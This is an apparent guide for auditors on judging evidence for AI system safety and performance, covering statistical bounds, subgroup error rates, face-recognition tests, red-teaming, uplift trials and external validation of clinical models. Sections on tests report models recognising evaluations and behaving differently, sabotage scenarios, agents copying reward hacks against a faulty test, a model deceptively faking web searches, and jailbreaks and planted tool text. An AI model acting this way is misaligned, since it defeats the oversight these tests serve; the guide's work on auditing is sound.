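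Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its questions. For example, a team might test 40 versions and keep the one with the best score. Some of that version's lead will be luck, so the lead will shrink on new questions.

When a system makes decisions about people, leakage can occur if the same person's records appear in both the training set and the test set. For example, someone who claims a benefit every month files nearly the same form 12 times a year. If the vendor splits old claims at random between the two sets, most test claims will closely match a claim in the training set, and the system will seem better at judging new claimants than it is. The vendor can prevent this by keeping all of each person's claims in the same set.

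An assessor can ask for several checks on whether test items leaked into the training data. A search of that data finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark files contain a "canary string", a unique run of characters. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on the file. Failing to reproduce it doesn't rule out leakage, because the model may have trained on a copy of the questions without the string. The best evidence is a score on fresh items that the developer has never had. If the model does about as well on those as on equally hard public items, leakage probably hasn't inflated its score on the public items by much.

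### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials of a chatbot and sees no dangerous answers. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough for the trials to have missed it. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

Call the true failure rate p. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

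(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 failure in 1,000. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, the test result is compatible with up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one a day. One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

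The rule doesn't hold if the trials aren't independent. A tester might write 30 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all the rewordings of a question alike, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer produced the test cases as well as how many it ran.

The rule also assumes that the trials are typical of use. Suppose the benefits system processes 3,000 typed claims without a fault, but 5% of real claims are scans of handwritten forms. The system could fail on every scan, making its overall failure rate 50 times the bound, and the test would not have revealed it. The assumption also fails when users look for weak points, or when a model behaves differently because it detects a test.

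### Forecasting rare failures

Few developers can run three million careful trials for every danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's models.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A tester who sends a query only once can't tell whether the model always refuses it or answers it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that each query produces the harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

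The following invented figures show the pattern they rely on:

| Number of different queries | Chance of harmful output from the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros in the right-hand column halves at each step, from eight to four to two to one. A developer who had measured only the first two rows could extend the pattern to forecast the others. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, so on a graph of log(−log Q) against log n, the points for large n fall near a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

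Researchers tested their method of forecasting risk in later use by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and up to 90,000 others as later use. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give a developer false confidence.

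The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

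The method assumes that test queries are of the same kind as those the system receives in use. It forecasts what happens when there are more queries, but not what happens when people ask different kinds of queries or change tactics after a refusal. The forecasts also use only ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change them considerably. They have been checked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions a day.

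Most of the experiments also used the model's internal word probabilities for one exact harmful sentence, which an outside assessor may not be able to see. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, which needs no such access. It gave reasonable forecasts but used much more computing per query. A forecast of trouble is a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because about a third of the main forecasts were too low.

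### Margins for smaller groups

Say that the benefits vendor tests its system on 2,000 claims, a third of which are wrong. The system catches 80% of the wrong ones and correctly passes 95% of the others, so it sorts 1,800 claims correctly and its accuracy is 90%. (It is lower than the 94.7% in normal use only because the test set contains far more wrong claims.) The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

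1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

If a system gets 90% of 2,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so its true accuracy on claims of this kind is probably between 88.7% and 91.3%. That is precise enough for most purposes.

But only 100 of the test claims come from people writing in a second language. If the system sorts 90 of those correctly, the accuracy is again 90%, but the margin is about 5.9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A vendor who reports "90% for both groups" hasn't shown that the system works equally well for both. Because halving a margin takes four times as many cases, the vendor would need 2,000 claims from the smaller group alone to get the same margin as for the whole test.

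The range is wider still for the error that matters most to claimants, which is flagging a correct claim. Only about 67 of those 100 claims are correct. If the system flags 10 of the 67, the error rate is 15%, with a range of roughly 6% to 23%. The contract's limit is 6%, so the group's true rate could be barely over the limit or almost four times the limit. People writing in a second language file 10% of the office's claims but make up only 5% of the test, so the vendor could have doubled their number by matching the test set to the office's real claimants.

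If an assessor compares 20 groups with the average at the 95% confidence level, about one will look different by chance even if the system treats them all alike. An alarming result from such a search is a good reason to test that group again on new cases, but it does not yet establish that the system treats the group differently.

### The impact ratio

Assessors of a hiring tool may be unable to calculate its error rates because they don't know which applicants would have done the job well. A common substitute is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. New York City's hiring-audit law requires this calculation, and US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination.

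The ratio is easy to calculate and check, but it doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked the best-qualified men and a random selection of women could have a perfect ratio of 1, even though many of the best-qualified women lost out. The ratio also omits people the job advert never reached. It is given without a margin of error, although it can vary widely when the numbers are small. If the tool had shortlisted six more women, the ratio would have been 0.93.

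Whether a system passes the four-fifths test can also depend on which outcome counts as "selection". If the benefits system catches wrong claims equally well in both groups, it flags 16.3% of all claims from people writing in a second language and 5.4% of everyone else's. If selection means being flagged, the impact ratio is 0.33, far below four-fifths. If it means being paid without delay, the rates are 83.7% and 94.6%, and the ratio is 0.88, which is above four-fifths. An assessor should ask for the underlying counts and work out the ratio for both outcomes.

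### NIST's face-recognition tests

Face recognition provides some of the best public evidence that a good average can hide uneven errors. The software gives two photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person. Developers send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on private photos, so leakage of test data into training is much less of a concern than with public benchmarks.

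In 2019, NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that a 2022 follow-up found the differences had shrunk, although the size of the improvement was hard to measure.

More recent results still show large differences between groups. In June 2026, Grother presented figures for a 2023 algorithm with its threshold set for an overall false match rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. It falsely matched about 1 pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times higher. The people in each pair had the same sex, age band and country of birth, which makes false matches more likely than between random strangers. A buyer who saw only the overall rate would not know that the software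 made false matches this often for one group.

NIST also tests searches, in which the software compares one photo with a whole gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with photos of about 654,000 people and a gallery of about 350,000, in eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a match. In examples from the results, the rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and 19 times higher for West African women. But at least one algorithm kept every group within three times the rate for East European women, so a buyer can avoid 200-fold differences by choosing such an algorithm.

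NIST warns that those ratios partly reflect who was in the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of women from the same region, the ratios of 200 for East Asian women and 19 for West African women become about 60 and 50 per enrolled woman, so the two groups are almost equally badly off. This correction is rough, because not all algorithms behave that way. But a police force or shop with a different gallery would get different ratios from the same software, so it can't copy NIST's figures into its own risk assessment.

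The remedy for an error depends on its cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin or sits too low for tall people can cause more missed matches in some groups than in others. Better lighting may fix that. Rates of false matches differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few faces from a group. In that case the deployer needs a different algorithm, or a higher threshold, which will also cause more missed matches.

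The tests also have gaps. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and its search test doesn't break results down by age, even though age made a large difference in the figures Grother presented. The test photos are also better than those from many security cameras. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce false matches, and cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system generated thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

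### The evidence to demand

An assessor should ask for the results of individual cases and not only the summary, since nearly everything else can be calculated from them. GAO tells auditors to run test cases through the model themselves to see whether they get the same results. For a claim about performance, the developer should be able to hand over:

- The number of cases behind each figure, how it chose them, and how many are independent. If a program generated variations, the assessor needs the number of originals.
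- An interval for every headline rate. For a test without failures, this means the upper bound, expressed as failures per day or year at the expected level of use.
- A table for each affected group with the number of cases, both kinds of error and their intervals. A group with too few cases should stay in the table with a note that the result is inconclusive, because dropping it hides the gap. Galdon Clavell (2023), in *AI Auditing*, a checklist written for the European Data Protection Board, asks for impact rates for each protected category, in the lab and in operation.
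- The checks for leakage, with their results, and a score on items that the developer couldn't have seen.
- A reason for each measure, and the results on at least one obvious alternative. The benefits vendor should have to explain why it chose accuracy when a program that flags nothing would score higher.

Small vendors will struggle to supply all of this, and some groups are so small that no affordable test could give a narrow interval. The deployer can then limit the system's effect on those groups, for example by having a caseworker review each case before any payment stops. If the developer has the data but won't share the counts, the assessor should treat the developer's claim as unsupported.

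## Tests that try to make the system fail

The failure-rate bounds above don't cover people who are looking for a system's weak points. Question 5 is about who tried to make the system fail before release, and how hard they tried. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers act like people looking for weak points, or put the system in situations where it might misbehave without anyone trying to make it.

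### How an adversarial test works

The testers begin by choosing a harm and describing who might cause it. At the benefits office, the harm could be wrong claims that the system fails to flag, and the attacker could be a gang that files hundreds of claims and notes which ones the office pays immediately. For an AI agent, the testers also have to describe what the attacker can reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who can only type messages from one who can also plant text in the material that the agent's tools return, or write to the agent's memory.

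AI teams often attack only the model and ignore easier routes to the same harm, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older practice in computer security. For example, someone who wants a false claim paid might find it easier to rely on tired caseworkers, who dismiss most flags after a glance, than to fool the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends red-teaming the whole system, from planning to retirement, as well as the model.

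The developer then decides who will test, what they can access and how long they have. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats the choice of testers, the versions they may use and the form of their findings as separate decisions. For the benefits system, former fraud investigators would know which lies people tell, and a programmer could submit thousands of variations overnight. Testers who see the score after each attempt will learn faster than a claimant who can observe only when the money arrives. The testers may have two weeks while the gang has years, and this extra access partly makes up for the difference.

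A rule for when to stop testing is easy to forget. If the team stops at the first serious failure, it won't know how many others exist. If it stops when the budget runs out, the timing of the findings matters as much as their number, because a team that found five new weaknesses on its last day would probably have found more the next day. One sensible rule, set before testing starts, is to continue until the testers have worked 40 hours without a new serious finding.

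Finally, the developer repairs the faults and the testers attack again. A repair may block only the exact wording a tester used, so the testers should also try variations. They should check that the repair hasn't caused new problems, such as flagging more correct claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to turn each successful attack into an automatic test that every later version must pass before release.

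### What "no serious failure found" means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found weaknesses in every system they tested, but the expert time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an increase from minutes to several hours. A one-hour test would probably have found the weakness in the older model but missed the one in the newer model.

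A rough calculation shows how much testing time matters. Suppose that experts need T hours on average to find an attack, and that their chance of success is the same in every hour. The chance that they find nothing in t hours is then e^(−t/T). If T is 10 hours, a two-hour test finds nothing 82% of the time, and a 30-hour test finds nothing only 5% of the time. By the rule of three, a 40-hour test that finds nothing suggests that T is at least 40/3, or about 13 hours, for people of similar skill using similar methods. Ten such people could do 40 hours of work in one morning. The estimate is crude because real testers' chance of success changes as they learn and run out of ideas, but readers can't make even this estimate if a report leaves out the hours and the testers' skill.

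*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows how to properly report a test that found no problem. The team had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people who reviewed a subset found only false alarms. The report describes the scenarios, states that the team tested a limited set of them, and acknowledges that its tests might miss a model that misbehaves only when confident it won't be caught. It also records that two of the models often refused the work, so readers know that a model with no recorded sabotage hadn't always done the task.

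### Human uplift trials

Breaking a model's safeguards is only harmful if the answers help somebody do damage. Researchers measure that help in a human uplift trial, where they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the AI. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined.

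In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone on five tasks requiring skills that someone would need to misuse biology. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

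Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people succeeded, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

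Other results suggested modest help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. A developer that had promised to withhold any model giving novices measurable help couldn't determine from these results whether it had to withhold one. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

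How much an AI system helps people (its "uplift") can depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Answering a question about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out, so a developer that cites only computer-based trials may overstate the danger. Laboratory trials alone may miss the help that AI gives with planning. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so uplift depends partly on how well people use the AI and could grow with practice even if the model stays the same.

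An assessor should also ask whether the safeguards were on. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of computer-attack skills with 157 participants, in which the improvements from using AI were mostly not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI were slowed down by refusals. The result therefore applies to models with at least some safeguards working, and is weaker evidence of how much the same models could help someone who had bypassed them.

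### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model in a safety test may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best in its family. The study shows that models can make this distinction when asked, but not that they make it unprompted during a test or act on it.

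Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found an even larger gap with the company's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

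A more realistic setting can remove some of the clues that a system is being tested. Souly and colleagues built a setting that closely imitated a real coding tool. When they ran ordinary tasks in it, even the best model could pick out the test from a pair of records only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot. An opportunity to sabotage safety research is unusual in itself, so a realistic setting cannot make the scenario look like ordinary work.

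An alarming result from an artificial test needs as much scrutiny as a reassuring one, because recognising a test can make a model look either more or less safe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' awareness of being tested shifted their safety-related behaviour in different directions, depending on the model. A model might also misbehave because it thinks the situation is a game without consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

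Some developers report how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. In the AISI study, one model did so in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of another in 17.1%, when both could reason before answering. Such counts are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Who the model thinks is asking

In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models also respond to who the user is. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The identity appeared where a coding assistant would normally find it, such as in the account's email address. The models estimated how they would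 behave in dilemmas and how likely they were to solve hard problems, graded answers, and handled requests on the border of what they should refuse.

When the user was well known in AI, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said and 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving the problems, and they gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. On borderline requests, the model showed suspicion of one safety researcher 7.3 percentage points less often than of an ordinary user, and of one prominent academic 14 percentage points more often. Outright refusals hardly changed on average. The model's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of the trials, so a reviewer who read it would almost never have noticed.

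The averages are small, and they probably overstate the effect across all tasks, because Zhong and colleagues scaled up only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. They also measured answers to fixed questions and mostly did not measure performance in long or critical work. But the study is still relevant to audits, because testers often log in from a recognisable organisation or use made-up names and companies, and either could affect the result. Running part of the test again from an ordinary account is an easy way to check whether it did.

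### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specially to satisfy the faulty test.

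When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Small changes in the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When one added sentence explained that code counted as accepted once it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, even though they had no teammate's work to copy. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the record was empty and the instructions lacked that sentence.

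Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the first cheater, and the others emerged during the experiment, so agents with a cheating neighbour may have differed from the rest in other ways. The same caution applies to the figures of 94% and 4%, because the cheats in that shared record came from live teammates. But in another experiment Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record, and going from none to one raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points in the three models tested. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

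The results may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a group of agents can also start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a flaw in the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones.

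An assessor has to ask whether the developer tested the system in the same setup it will run in. Suppose the benefits office replaces its single model with 20 agents that check documents and share notes on settled claims. If one agent marks a document as verified without opening it, and the claim goes through, its note becomes an example for the other 19. A test of one agent with no shared notes would not reveal this. The test should use the same number of agents, shared files, standing instructions and method of accepting work that the office will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold, so a finding based on a test of one agent should state that the agent worked alone.

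### Sampling real use

If models can recognise tests, one answer is to watch them when no test is going on. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that checking random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

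Chiodo is right that real use is the best evidence of how a model normally behaves, because no tester has to guess what people will ask and nothing in the conversation looks staged. Steinhardt objects that a sample of real use can contain only what people have already done with a released system, so somebody may already have been harmed.

The OpenAI study describes a partial solution. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The model labelled these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. When the frequency of a kind of bad behaviour later changed by at least half, the replays had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts that the company normally uses. Reviewing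 the replays would also have revealed a new form of deception in one model, which used a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Replays still leave much of Steinhardt's objection unanswered. For GPT-5.4, the forecast from replays was that the same deception would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts of that model's rates were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Replays also can't show what people will attempt with an ability that the old model lacked, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. Of these methods, only deliberate attacks can be used to look for such a disaster before anyone has encountered it. An assessor should expect a developer to combine deliberate attacks with replays before release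 and samples of real use afterwards.

### What to ask the developer for

The assessor should start with the testers' logs, because a summary can leave out sessions that went badly. Each entry should give the date, the system version, the tester's background and access, the hours spent and every attempt, including those that failed. For agents, the log should also include tool calls and messages between agents, because an agent can take a forbidden step and still give a harmless final answer. The assessor can then add up the hours, see when testers made the last serious finding and compare that with the stopping rule.

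The assessor should next ask for a list of every finding and what happened to it. If the benefits vendor's testers reported 14 weaknesses and the vendor repaired nine, the assessor needs to know who agreed to release the system with the other five, and why. For the nine repairs, the vendor should supply results from repeat tests on the version the office runs, including variations on the original attacks.

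A comparison of behaviour in testing and in use is the hardest evidence to obtain. The developer should measure the same behaviour in the same way before and after release, and report how often the model recognised the tests, both when asked and in its reasoning. It should also repeat some tests from an ordinary account and test agents in the full group they work in. Suppose a chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing but refuses only 90% of similar ones in use. The developer may have a good explanation, such as users rephrasing requests after a refusal, but it should stop quoting the 99% figure until it has tested that explanation.

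## Tests repeated by outsiders

A developer that tests its own system also chooses the data, the definition of success and when to stop. Question 6 is whether anyone outside the company has repeated the results. In external validation, people other than the developer test a system on data the developer didn't supply. Hospitals offer some of the clearest examples because they can compare the system's prediction for each patient with what later happened.

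### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

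In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's area under the curve was only 0.63.

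With the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Most of the 843 patients received antibiotics in time; only 183 didn't, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff who answer that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal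 government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients. Question 3 applies here too, because Epic's test didn't measure what a hospital would assume it measured.

The Michigan team could check the claim without Epic's help or a look inside the model because their hospital already had the scores and the patients' records. The study covered only one health system, though, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

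### The second version

The 2021 figures no longer apply to hospitals that have updated to Epic's second version, released in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outsiders broadly confirmed its claim. They got Epic's figure from a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff, which other hospitals can't consult.

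The new version still raises many false alarms. The researchers set the alert at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cut-off score required ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could easily miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts, so it has to repeat the test on its own patients.

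The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the alert caught about 42% there.

Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that the study's definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, and all four sites had already used alerts from the first version, so this effect was probably small.

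By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. An auditor should therefore check which version a hospital uses before quoting either study.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A test on existing records can show how well a system's scores match what happened, but not whether patients do better when staff use it. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the system.

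The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening included about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scans, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The increase doesn't seem to have come from recalling more healthy women for further tests. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (The Lancet, January 2026) that both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

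The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that didn't find them and the next one (or within two years of a woman's last screening). The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, which works out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 (35% fewer interval cancers with AI) to 1.18 (18% more), so the difference isn't statistically significant.

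Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard practice, and defined "much worse" in advance as a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% higher rate, so the system narrowly passed, but the trial did not prove a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

The trial gives better evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers at screening. If the total is cancers found at screening plus interval cancers, screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, or 80.5%, and about 74% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later. Others might never have caused harm,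 though the expert panel considers this less likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. These figures don't measure how many deaths the system prevents.

### What randomisation adds

If researchers had instead run the AI on 106,000 old scans, it might have marked spots that no radiologist followed up at the time. Without a biopsy, the researchers often couldn't have told whether such a spot was a false alarm or a missed cancer. They also couldn't have known how a radiologist would respond to the mark. A radiologist might dismiss a correct mark, or rely on the AI too much and read less carefully. In the trial, radiologists used the system with real patients, so the trial's results include both effects.

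As in the human uplift trials, random assignment also makes it unlikely that other differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones, explain the result. The sepsis researchers had no comparable control group, and they say their study can't show whether the second version saves lives.

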